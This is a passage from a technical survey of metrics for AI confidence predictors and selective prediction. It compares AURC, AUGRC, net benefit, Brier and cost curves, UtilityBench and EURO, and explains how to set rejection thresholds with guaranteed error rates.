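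AURC has no such relation to AUROC and accuracy, so a system can score better on AURC while being worse on both. Suppose two systems, each with its own predictor, run on 20 inputs. System P fails on the inputs ranked 1st, 19th and 20th, and System Q fails on those ranked 10th to 13th.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| AURC | 0.188 | 0.125 |
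| AUGRC | 0.054 | 0.090 |

Q scores better on AURC than P because P's one confident failure adds 0.18 to its AURC. Traub and colleagues show similar reversals on an artificial example and on real images.

The experiments cover 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. Both rankings were stable across 500 resamples of each test set, so the differences come from the measures and not from chance.

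On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, AURC rated the confidence score MCD-PE above another, DG-Res, although DG-Res had higher accuracy and better confidence ranking. Switching to AUGRC moved DG-Res from eighth to third place and MCD-PE from fifth to seventh. DG-Res had 446 failures, but its AURC penalty came mainly from a few very confident ones. The most confident failures of both methods were photographs that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. AURC can therefore amplify the grading errors described in the previous section, since a good predictor is confident when the system's answer is right but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

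These experiments show that the choice of measure changes the ranking of methods, but not which ranking would be more useful to an operator. They don't include language models.

### The case for AURC

AURC's weight on confident failures is useful to an operator who will accept only the most certain answers. System P's most confident answer is wrong. An operator who accepted only the top five inputs would have a selective risk of 20 percent with P and zero with Q, so ranking Q higher, as AURC does, would be correct for that operator. If an operator can tolerate almost no errors, a method that gives even a few failures its highest confidence may be unusable, however well it ranks the rest.

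AURC also averages the error rate on accepted inputs, which is the risk that matters to someone who receives an answer. AUGRC divides errors by all inputs, including rejected ones, so it can make a strict policy look safer than it is for that person. If a system rejects 90 percent of inputs and gets half of the rest wrong, its generalized risk is only 5 percent, even though half of the accepted answers are wrong.

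But if the operator will accept only a small share of inputs, the rest of the curve is irrelevant, and AURC still includes it. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC, limited to the range of coverage that could occur in use. AURC can be limited in the same way, which focuses on strict thresholds more directly than weighting the whole curve does.

Researchers have mostly stayed with AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it popular, and other papers from that year use it for tasks as different as identifying molecules and screening for cervical cancer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Its list of ranking measures includes AUROC, AURC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the prediction rejection ratio, but not AUGRC. Of the 146 papers that predicted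 correctness, 81 reported only ranking measures, which don't show whether the predicted probabilities were right.

Yu and colleagues are among those who report AUGRC, which they give alongside the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. One of their results shows that AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking. Their method, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself when right, gave the Llama model an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 after training on correctness alone. But the AUGRCs were almost equal, at 0.210 and 0.212, probably because training on correctness alone had made the model slightly more accurate.

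When two predictors score the answers of the same system, the accuracy term in AUGRC is the same for both, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on diagnosing rare diseases, reports only AUROC for this reason. The main advantage of AUGRC is therefore in comparing systems or training methods that differ in accuracy.

### When the area and the operating point disagree

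Systems P and Q also show why no area can replace the risk at the coverage that an operator will use.

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Risk with P | Risk with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 45% | 11% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 18 | 90% | 6% | 22% |

Q has the better AURC, even though it is four times as risky as P at 90 percent coverage. P has the better AUGRC but is the worse choice for anyone who accepts fewer than ten inputs. The two curves cross at 50 percent coverage, so the safer system depends on how much work the operator wants to automate.

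*One Score, Two Decisions* may show this in real data. It compares two confidence measures from the same program, the raw score of the best candidate and the margin, which is usually that candidate's lead over the runner-up. With one search method, the margin did better over the whole curve, but the raw score did better by 8.2 percentage points at the paper's 10 percent operating point. There were too few data to settle either difference, so the estimates conflict but don't prove a reversal.

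A simple remedy is to report a few points on the curve alongside the area under it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests answers to scientific questions, reports AURC with the risk at 80 and 90 percent coverage, and *ShiftGuard* reports the risk at 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent. An operator with a specific risk tolerance should also report the coverage at that tolerance, with a confidence interval from a bootstrap that chooses the threshold again in every resample.

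Like AUROC, all of these measures leave out how much harm each failure does. If a dangerous failure and a trivial one swapped places in the ranking, the curve would not change. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that any measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers has this limitation, and that the system with lower utility can have a strictly better AURC when some errors do more harm than others.

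### Whether language models meet a stated error target

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an operator who sets a target error rate gets that rate. They used four small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B) and three sets of 1,000 questions each: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer options). They used 70 percent of each set for training, 15 percent for choosing thresholds and 15 percent for testing. A language model graded the answers.

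Their strongest baseline was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of ten sampled answers differ and is zero when all ten mean the same thing. They compared it with a correctness probe, which uses the model's activations before it answers to predict whether the answer will be correct. They also combined the two in a logistic regression.

Semantic entropy fails to flag wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers had zero entropy, including both correct and incorrect ones. No threshold can separate tied inputs, so the error rate on accepted answers can't fall below the error rate of this group. If 20 percent of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, an operator with a 5 percent target has to reject every answer. The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

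To measure how well a policy meets its target, Phillips and colleagues defined target calibration error. For each target $\alpha$ from 5 to 30 percent, they chose the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping the error rate within $\alpha$ on the threshold-setting questions. They then measured the selective risk $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ on the test questions and averaged the difference over the targets:

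$$\text{TCE}=\operatorname{mean}_{\alpha}\left|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha\right|.$$

These are the results on TriviaQA, where lower is better for both measures:

| Model | Entropy alone: excess AURC / TCE | Entropy and probe: excess AURC / TCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 / 0.041 | 0.055 / 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 / 0.045 | 0.046 / 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 / 0.215 | 0.138 / 0.057 |
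| Ministral 8B | 0.066 / 0.036 | 0.073 / 0.029 |

For Qwen and Ministral, which method is better depends on the measure. Adding the probe halved Qwen's excess AURC but moved its actual error rate further from the targets. That 0.032 difference is only about as large as the standard deviation of the less certain estimate, so it could be due to chance.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves both measures. Their averages support this more clearly than the table does, because the averages also include weaker baselines. On TriviaQA, for example, a baseline that used only the probability of the answer's words had an average TCE of 0.19. Adding the probe lowered this to 0.06, but the probe alone did equally well. On MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17 to 23 percent of questions correctly, no method came close to meeting the targets.

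TCE has weaknesses as a safety measure. With a target of 10 percent, it penalizes an error rate of 2 percent as much as one of 18 percent, although only the second exceeds the target. It also ignores coverage, so it doesn't show how many answers the policy accepted. When a policy rejects everything, the calculation uses the model's overall error rate, as if the policy had accepted everything. This probably explains why six of the seven methods had the same TCE of 0.657 for Gemma on MedicalQA.

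The sample size also limits how small TCE can be. Each threshold came from 150 questions. If a policy accepts 60 of them, an error rate near 5 percent has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so even a perfect ranking would often miss a strict target by that much.

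## Weighing errors against rejections: net benefit and cost curves

A limit on selective risk doesn't account for what an operator loses by rejecting an input that the system would have handled correctly. An operator who can assign values to right and wrong answers can use them to derive the threshold for accepting an input, then score a predictor by the net value of the answers accepted at that threshold.

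### The accept rule

Suppose a right answer gains $G$, a wrong answer loses $L$, and a rejected input scores zero. If the system succeeds on an input with probability $s$, accepting it has an expected value of $sG-(1-s)L$. This is positive when

$$s > t = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $G$. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 0.8, and if it does 99 times as much, the threshold is 0.99. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts $\lambda$ for a wrong one, so its threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Terven and colleagues give $1-\tau$ for a right answer and subtract $\tau$ for a wrong one, so their threshold is $\tau$.

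The rule uses the true success probability, but an operator has only a prediction. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) shows how to choose a threshold when predictions may be miscalibrated by up to a known amount. The chosen threshold minimizes the worst-case loss relative to the best threshold in hindsight. In one of the paper's medical examples, the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one, so with calibrated predictions a doctor should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 5 percent. If the predictions may be off, it makes sense to also treat a patient with a predicted risk of 4 percent, because an underestimate would do far more harm than an overestimate. If accepting a failure is 19 times as bad as rejecting a success, an operator's threshold is 0.95, and the same caution would mean rejecting an input with a predicted success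 probability of 0.96. The adjustment matters only when one mistake is much worse than the other.

Telling a language model the payoffs does not replace applying the threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, models chose whether to answer after being told the penalty for a wrong answer. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, and applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the results. On two sets of very hard questions, the models' average score fell below zero as the penalty rose, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

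### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit is what a predictor earns per input at threshold $t$, in units of one right answer:

$$NB(t)=\frac{N_{\text{right accepted}}}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{wrong accepted}}}{n}.$$

The factor $t/(1-t)$ equals $L/G$, the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer. A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for medical predictions in 2006, plots net benefit against $t$. It usually includes two baselines that need no predictor, rejecting everything and accepting everything. The net benefit of rejecting everything is zero. Accepting everything has a net benefit of $q-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-q)$, where $q$ is the base rate, and this falls to zero when $t=q$.

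On the ten inputs, the results are:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer, in right answers | Accepted: right / wrong | Net benefit | Accept all | Reject all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 6 / 3 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 / 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 / 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 / 1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 / 0 | 0.2 | −3 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the predictor is worse than rejecting everything, even though its AUROC is 0.79. The operator accepts input 3, which has a prediction of 0.85, but the system fails on it, and the harm outweighs the benefit of three right answers. At 0.9, the operator rejects input 3 and the predictor is useful again.

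Net benefit equals Terven and colleagues' utility, which is coverage times $(1-\text{risk}-t)$, divided by $1-t$. A predictor therefore beats rejecting everything only if its selective risk is below $1-t$. At a threshold of $t = 0.8$ the limit is 20 percent, and the predictor's selective risk is 25 percent, so it does worse than rejecting everything.

Terven and colleagues found a case where a predictor improved on its competitor but was still not worth using. They used their separately trained scorer to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Compared with the model's own recalibrated confidence, the scorer raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered the error rate on released answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. On NQ-Open, the scorer also had higher average utility than the model's own confidence, but lower than never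 answering, which a comparison of the two predictors alone would not have shown.

A poor net benefit can come from bad ranking or bad calibration. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) suggests adding an upper envelope to the decision curve to tell them apart. For each cost ratio, the envelope shows the net benefit of the best cutoff on the predictor's scores. On the ten inputs with $t=0.8$, the best cutoff accepts only the top two and gives a net benefit of 0.2 instead of −0.1, so recalibration could fix the problem. The envelope tends to be too high because the evaluator chooses the best cutoff using the test labels.

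Estimates of net benefit become very imprecise at high thresholds. Suppose an operator with a threshold of 0.99 accepts 500 of 1,000 test inputs, and 5 of the answers are wrong. The net benefit is $0.495-99\times0.005=0$, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.44. Replacing one wrong answer with a right one would raise the net benefit by 0.1.

### Adding a cost for each rejection

Rejecting an input often has a cost, such as a reviewer's time or a customer's delay. If each rejection costs $R$, accepting is better when $sG-(1-s)L>-R$, so the threshold becomes

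$$t=\frac{L-R}{L+G}.$$

With $G=1$ and $L=4$, a rejection cost of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, and a cost of 1 lowers it to 0.6. If the rejection cost is at least as large as the loss from a wrong answer, the operator should accept everything.

With a rejection cost of 1, the old threshold of 0.8 gives three right answers, one wrong answer and six rejections on the ten inputs, for a total of $3-4-6=-7$. The new threshold of 0.6 gives five right answers, one wrong answer and four rejections, for a total of $5-4-4=-3$. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both score −10.

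The same decision curve works if the operator measures payoffs relative to rejection. A right answer then gains $G+R$, a wrong one loses $L-R$, and the ratio of loss to gain again equals $t/(1-t)$. If rejection has a positive payoff, for instance because a person or a stronger system then handles the input well, $R$ is negative and the threshold rises.

### Cost curves and Brier curves

A cost curve plots the loss from two mistakes, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, against the cost proportion $c=L/(L+G)$, which equals the optimal threshold. By convention, accepting a wrong answer has weight $2c$ and rejecting a right one has weight $2(1-c)$. *Technical Note* (2011), by Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, explains that the weights add up to 2 so that the loss is on the same scale as an ordinary error rate. At $c=0.5$ both weights are 1, so the loss is the share of wrong decisions.

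If the operator never moves the threshold, the loss is a straight line in $c$. Drawing the line for every possible threshold and keeping the lowest point at each $c$ gives the optimal cost curve. A Brier curve instead assumes that the operator trusts the predictions and sets the threshold equal to $c$:

$$B(c)=2\left[(1-c)\,\frac{N_{\text{right rejected}}}{n}+c\,\frac{N_{\text{wrong accepted}}}{n}\right].$$

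The area under this curve is the Brier score. To see why, take an input with prediction $p$. If the system succeeds on it, the operator loses $2(1-c)$ whenever $c$ is above $p$. If the system fails, the operator loses $2c$ whenever $c$ is at most $p$. Averaging over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_p^1 2(1-c)\,dc=(1-p)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^p 2c\,dc=p^2,$$

which are the squared errors for a success and a failure. The Brier score is therefore the average loss of an operator for whom every cost proportion is equally likely. On the ten inputs it is 0.1735, of which 0.125 lies under the optimal cost curve. The other 0.0485 is the calibration term from the earlier decomposition.

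This interpretation depends on how the operator chooses the threshold. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri compared two models under three threshold rules, each time treating all cost proportions as equally likely. Model A had the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67), and model B had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33).

| How the operator sets the threshold | Average loss, model A | Average loss, model B |
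|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share accepted follows the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Under the third rule, the operator accepts half of the inputs if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a tenth if accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The average loss then depends only on AUROC and the base rate. The paper concludes that accuracy is the right summary for the first rule, the Brier score for the second and AUROC for the third. Model A is the better choice here only for an operator who uses the order of its predictions and ignores their values.

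### Why averages over thresholds can disagree

Millard and colleagues showed that decision curves and Brier curves carry the same information at any one threshold, since

$$NB(t)=q-\frac{B(t)}{2(1-t)}.$$

The two measures therefore always prefer the same predictor at a given threshold, but they can disagree once someone averages over several. On the ten inputs:

| | Net benefit: predictor | Net benefit: reject all | Brier loss: predictor | Brier loss: reject all |
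|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0.8$ | −0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| $t=0.9$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The predictor has a higher average net benefit than rejecting everything, but the same average Brier loss. In net benefit, a right answer is always worth 1, and the penalty for a wrong one rises from 4 at the lower threshold to 9 at the higher one. In Brier loss, the value of a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one have a constant sum, so a right answer is worth less at the higher threshold.

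Millard and colleagues found that neither assumption holds in general. One of their examples is prostate cancer screening, where older patients may need a higher threshold for a biopsy because they have fewer years to gain and a greater risk of complications. Both costs change with age, so the value of a detected cancer should not be fixed, and there is no particular reason to expect the sum of the costs to stay constant either. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the costs for each use instead of accepting those built into either plot. For an AI system, averaging net benefit would suit users who value right answers equally but suffer different amounts of harm from wrong ones.

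### Averaging only over plausible costs

The Brier score averages over all cost ratios, including ones that no operator would consider. An operator who gives medical advice may be unsure whether a wrong answer does 10 or 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, but knows that the ratio isn't one half. Assel and colleagues (2017) criticized the Brier score for this reason and recommended net benefit at specific thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, from $a$ to $b$.

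The calculation needs only two squared errors per input. First the evaluator clips each prediction to the range, so that any prediction below $a$ becomes $a$ and any above $b$ becomes $b$. The average loss is then

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\left[\operatorname{mean}\big(y-\operatorname{clip}(p)\big)^2-\operatorname{mean}\big(y-\operatorname{clip}(y)\big)^2\right].$$

This formula is correct for the doubled costs used in the Brier curve. Flores and colleagues give it for costs of $c$ and $1-c$, but the true average for those costs is half as large. The factor of two doesn't affect any ranking.

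Suppose everyone agrees that the threshold for the ten inputs should lie between 0.8 and 0.9. Over this range, the average loss is 0.2025 for the predictor and 0.18 for rejecting every input. A constant prediction of 0.6 rejects every input in this range, so it has a lower loss than the predictor here, although the predictor does much better over all thresholds.

The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper. It scores predictions of 0.3 and 0.1 the same, because an operator with a threshold above 0.8 rejects both. It also has fewer informative inputs, and in this example the predictor scores worse than the constant entirely because of input 3.

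Flores and colleagues tested the method on predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors may prescribe the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, which guidelines have set at 1.66 and at 3 percent and other publications at 2 percent. One of the four models used a 2 percent threshold in its training. It had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. But it had the lowest average loss between 1.66 and 3 percent, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662, and still had the lowest after moderate changes to the range. This is only one dataset, but it shows that a model chosen by its ordinary Brier score can be the wrong one for the decision.

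Flores and colleagues also surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, using a language model to identify the measures in each. Over half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences reported accuracy, while fewer than 15 percent used a proper score such as the Brier score. They recommend net benefit when the threshold is known, and a Brier score or log loss over a plausible range of thresholds when it isn't. They reserve ranking measures such as AUROC for operators with a quota, for example a team that can check only 50 answers a day.

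### UtilityBench: costs that differ between questions

Using the same penalty for every wrong answer is often unrealistic, because a wrong drug dose can kill while a mistake in a practice algebra problem does little harm. *UtilityBench* therefore gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty $L_i$. Half of the questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets. The other half lack necessary information or rest on false premises, so the right response is to refuse.

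To set the costs, language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model then combined these choices into a continuous scale. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L_i$, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. Under these payoffs, a model should answer an answerable question when its chance of being right is at least

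$$\frac{L_i-2}{L_i+1}.$$

For a cost of 14, this is 0.8. For a cost of 2 or less, it is zero, so even a wild guess is better than refusing.

The summary score, UtilityAUC, is like the area under a risk-coverage curve that takes costs into account. The evaluator ranks the responses by confidence and, for each $k$, keeps the top $k$ and replaces the rest with refusals. The evaluator then averages the utility over all values of $k$ and rescales the result so that the worst possible score is 0 and the best is 1.

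The table shows four of the 20 models tested, all without extended reasoning:

| Model | Right answers on answerable questions | Refusals where required | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of all 20 models, but its UtilityAUC was well below that of Gemini 3.6 Flash because it answered many questions it should have refused. Extended reasoning similarly raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 60.5 to 73.7 percent but lowered its UtilityAUC from 0.748 to 0.691.

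These results reflect the benchmark's design as well as the models. Half of its questions require refusal, which is probably a far larger share than most systems encounter, and this favors cautious models. The main comparison also used only whether a model answered or refused, so it didn't test how well the models ranked their answers. In a separate test on 3,000 questions, ranking by stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 for all five models.

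The costs are uncertain. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, the correlation between their ranking and the language models' ranking was 0.71. The ranking of the 20 models was fairly stable when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal ranged from 0.5 to 4, but changed substantially when the penalty was 16 or more.

### EURO: comparing a predictor with perfect decisions

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a score called expected utility renormalized by the oracle, or EURO. It is the value of the operator's correct decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

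$$\text{EURO}(t)=\frac{(1-t)\,N_{\text{right accepted}}+t\,N_{\text{wrong rejected}}}{(1-t)\,N_{\text{right}}+t\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

The score is 1 if every decision is correct and 0 if every decision is wrong. Its average over all thresholds is called AUC-EURO, and the researchers also report separate averages for low, medium and high thresholds.

AUC-EURO was developed because ECE gives a perfect score to a constant prediction of the base rate. For a system with 50 percent accuracy, that constant prediction gets an AUC-EURO of 0.75, while perfect predictions get 1. But the Brier score already makes this distinction. At 50 percent accuracy, the denominator is the same for every threshold, and AUC-EURO equals one minus the Brier score. At other accuracies, AUC-EURO weights the thresholds differently than the Brier score does.

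A predictor can score well on EURO and still be worse than rejecting every input, because EURO's zero point is a policy that gets everything wrong. On the ten inputs with a threshold of 0.8, the predictor's EURO is 0.68, while rejecting everything gets 0.73. An evaluator who reports EURO should therefore include the accept-all and reject-all scores, as a decision curve does.

Subramani and colleagues also built a predictor that feeds a model's activations to a random forest. They tested several versions on six small models and three tasks, and compared them with methods that recalibrate the probability the model gave to its own output. They measured calibration error with smooth ECE.

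| Task | Recalibrated probability: calibration error / AUC-EURO | One activation-based version: calibration error / AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.81 |
| Calling software tools | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.06 / 0.88 |
| Summarising papers | 0.08 / 0.77 | 0.09 / 0.78 |

For tool calls, choosing a method by calibration error would have favored the recalibrated probabilities, although the activations led to much better decisions. The recalibrated probabilities mostly stayed close to the base rate, which kept their calibration error low but made it hard to tell good calls from bad ones. On the summaries, all the methods scored 0.92 at high thresholds, probably because each rejected nearly everything.

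### When the costs are unknown or disputed

Operators often don't know how much harm a wrong answer does, and the people affected may disagree about it. Experts still haven't agreed on the threshold for tamoxifen after decades of use, and human and language-model judges of *UtilityBench* questions only partly agreed on which mistakes were worse. A precise net benefit based on a guess about harm can give a false impression of rigor. A vendor can also choose the guess that gives a favorable result. On the ten inputs, it could report the net benefit of 0.2 at a threshold of 0.9 and omit the −0.1 at 0.8.

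The usual reply is that a metric with no stated costs still assumes some. Accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. The Brier score treats every cost proportion as equally likely. Log loss also averages over cost proportions, but Flores and colleagues show that it weights each proportion $c$ by $1/[c(1-c)]$, which emphasizes cases where one mistake is far worse than the other. They also cite a 2009 argument by Hand that, for calibrated predictions, the predictor's own scores in effect determine the costs that AUROC assumes. *Threshold Choice Methods* disputes that this makes AUROC unsuitable for measuring loss, since AUROC also corresponds to a uniform range of costs if the operator sets the share of answers accepted.

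The reply is convincing when someone uses a summary score to choose between predictors whose decision curves cross, because one predictor is then better at some costs and worse at others, and any single score has to weight those costs somehow. The reply is weaker when someone reports AUROC only to describe a ranking. It also shows only that an operator's guess at the costs is open to criticism, not that the guess is better than the default costs.

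People often don't need to agree on how bad a wrong answer is. The predictor for the ten inputs beats both baselines whenever the harm of a wrong answer is between 1/9 and 3 times the benefit of a right one, so people whose estimates fall within that range can agree to use it. If the harm is between 3 and about 5.7 times the benefit, rejecting everything is better. An evaluator can plot the decision curve over the range of ratios that people have seriously proposed, and should fix that range before seeing the results.

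Some people will refuse to say how many right answers would offset a serious harm. They can set a limit on the error rate instead, but they still have to decide how many right answers to give up for a stricter limit.

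## Setting a rejection threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An operator who sets a limit on the error rate needs a threshold that will keep errors within that limit on new inputs. A threshold chosen because it did well on the test inputs usually has a higher error rate on new ones.

Suppose a system gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and the predictions are unrelated to whether an answer is correct, so the true selective risk is 10 percent at every threshold. The operator wants a risk of at most 5 percent. There is a 39 percent chance that the 20 inputs with the highest predictions include at most one wrong answer, in which case a threshold that accepts only those inputs will seem to meet the limit. Trying more thresholds raises the chance that at least one will seem to meet it by luck.

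Phillips and colleagues chose their thresholds this way, using a calibration set of graded inputs kept aside for the purpose. When they scored Ministral 8B's answers to the BioASQ questions by entropy alone, the error rate on new questions was well above the strict targets. The choice of threshold was only part of the problem, because entropy also fails to detect wrong answers that the model gives confidently.

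### One threshold fixed in advance

The simplest guarantee is for a threshold that the operator fixed before seeing the calibration labels. If the system got $k$ of the $m$ accepted calibration inputs wrong, the upper bound on its selective risk is the value $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true risk is $b$. The operator chooses $\delta$, the tolerated chance that the bound is wrong, so $\delta=0.05$ gives 95 percent confidence. With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^m=\delta$, so the required number of accepted inputs is $\ln\delta/\ln(1-b)$, rounded up.

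| Errors among accepted inputs | Accepted inputs needed for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

Rejected inputs don't count toward these numbers. If the threshold accepts a fifth of the inputs, a 1 percent limit on the error rate requires about 1,500 graded inputs, even if the system makes no errors on the accepted ones.

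The system also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true risk is 0.5 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 accepted inputs without an error. An operator with that much data will therefore usually fail to certify a 1 percent limit, even though the system meets it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that this is the tightest possible bound in this setting. Simpler formulas can require many more inputs. For a 5 percent limit, Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, requires about 600 error-free inputs instead of 59.

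The bound assumes that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the same source as future inputs. Ten runs on each of six tasks don't count as 60 independent inputs.

### What the guarantee covers

Guarantees with similar wording can limit different error rates. Some methods limit selective risk, and others limit generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Generalized risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, so at low coverage even a strict limit on it allows a very high selective risk. This is what a 2 percent limit on generalized risk permits:

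| Coverage | Accepted, out of 10,000 inputs | Wrong answers allowed | Selective risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 100% |

Such a limit may suit a company that has budgeted for a certain number of refunds, but not a customer who receives one of the accepted answers.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show how large the difference can be in practice. They used conformal prediction, a standard method, to predict which molecules are active against HIV. The method gives each molecule a set of possible labels, and at least 90 percent of these sets contain the right label. But only 3 percent of the molecules were active, and about 80 percent of those given "active" as their only label were inactive. Even with a 99 percent guarantee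 over all molecules, more than 35 percent of these selections were wrong.

Guarantees also differ in whether they hold on average or with high confidence. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true risk of 1 percent, and the other half to one with a true risk of 9 percent. The average risk is 5 percent, which satisfies a guarantee of 5 percent on average, although half of the method's users have a risk almost twice as high. A guarantee with 95 percent confidence allows at most one calibration set in 20 to lead to a threshold whose true risk is above the limit, but it doesn't restrict how far above the limit that risk can be.

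### Searching many thresholds with high confidence

Operators usually want to compare many thresholds and choose the one with the highest coverage. They can do this and keep the error-rate guarantee if they make each test stricter or restrict the order in which they test the thresholds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, uses a binary search:

1. Sort the $n$ calibration inputs by prediction and start with the threshold in the middle.
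2. Compute the exact binomial bound, with $\delta/\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ in the place of $\delta$.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. After $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

If the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound the algorithm returns. The operator still has to check the bound, because it can be far above the target if the predictor ranks inputs badly.

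With 5,000 calibration inputs there are 13 steps, so at 95 percent confidence a 5 percent limit requires 109 error-free accepted inputs instead of 59. The proof also appears to have a gap, because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance. After the first step, the next threshold depends on the calibration labels, so the true confidence may be somewhat lower than stated. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds that the search could reach would fix this but reduce coverage somewhat.

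In tests on three sets of photographs with $\delta=0.001$, the error rate on new images never exceeded the returned bound. On ImageNet, where the network ResNet-50 could give five guesses per image, a 2 percent target allowed it to answer 59 percent of new images with an error rate of 1.9 percent. On CIFAR-100, with the same target, the error rate was 1.2 percent on the calibration images and 1.9 percent on new ones. The calibration error rate was therefore too optimistic, but the error rate on new images was still within the bound of 1.97 percent. The gap was unusually large for these experiments, and some of it could be chance.

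Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the search as a set of hypothesis tests. The operator lists the thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that its selective risk exceeds the limit $\alpha$. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$:

$$p=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

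The Bonferroni version certifies every threshold whose p-value is at most $\delta/N$, where $N$ is the number of thresholds on the list, and the operator can then choose any of them. With 100 thresholds, certifying a 5 percent error limit at 95 percent confidence requires at least 149 accepted inputs with no errors.

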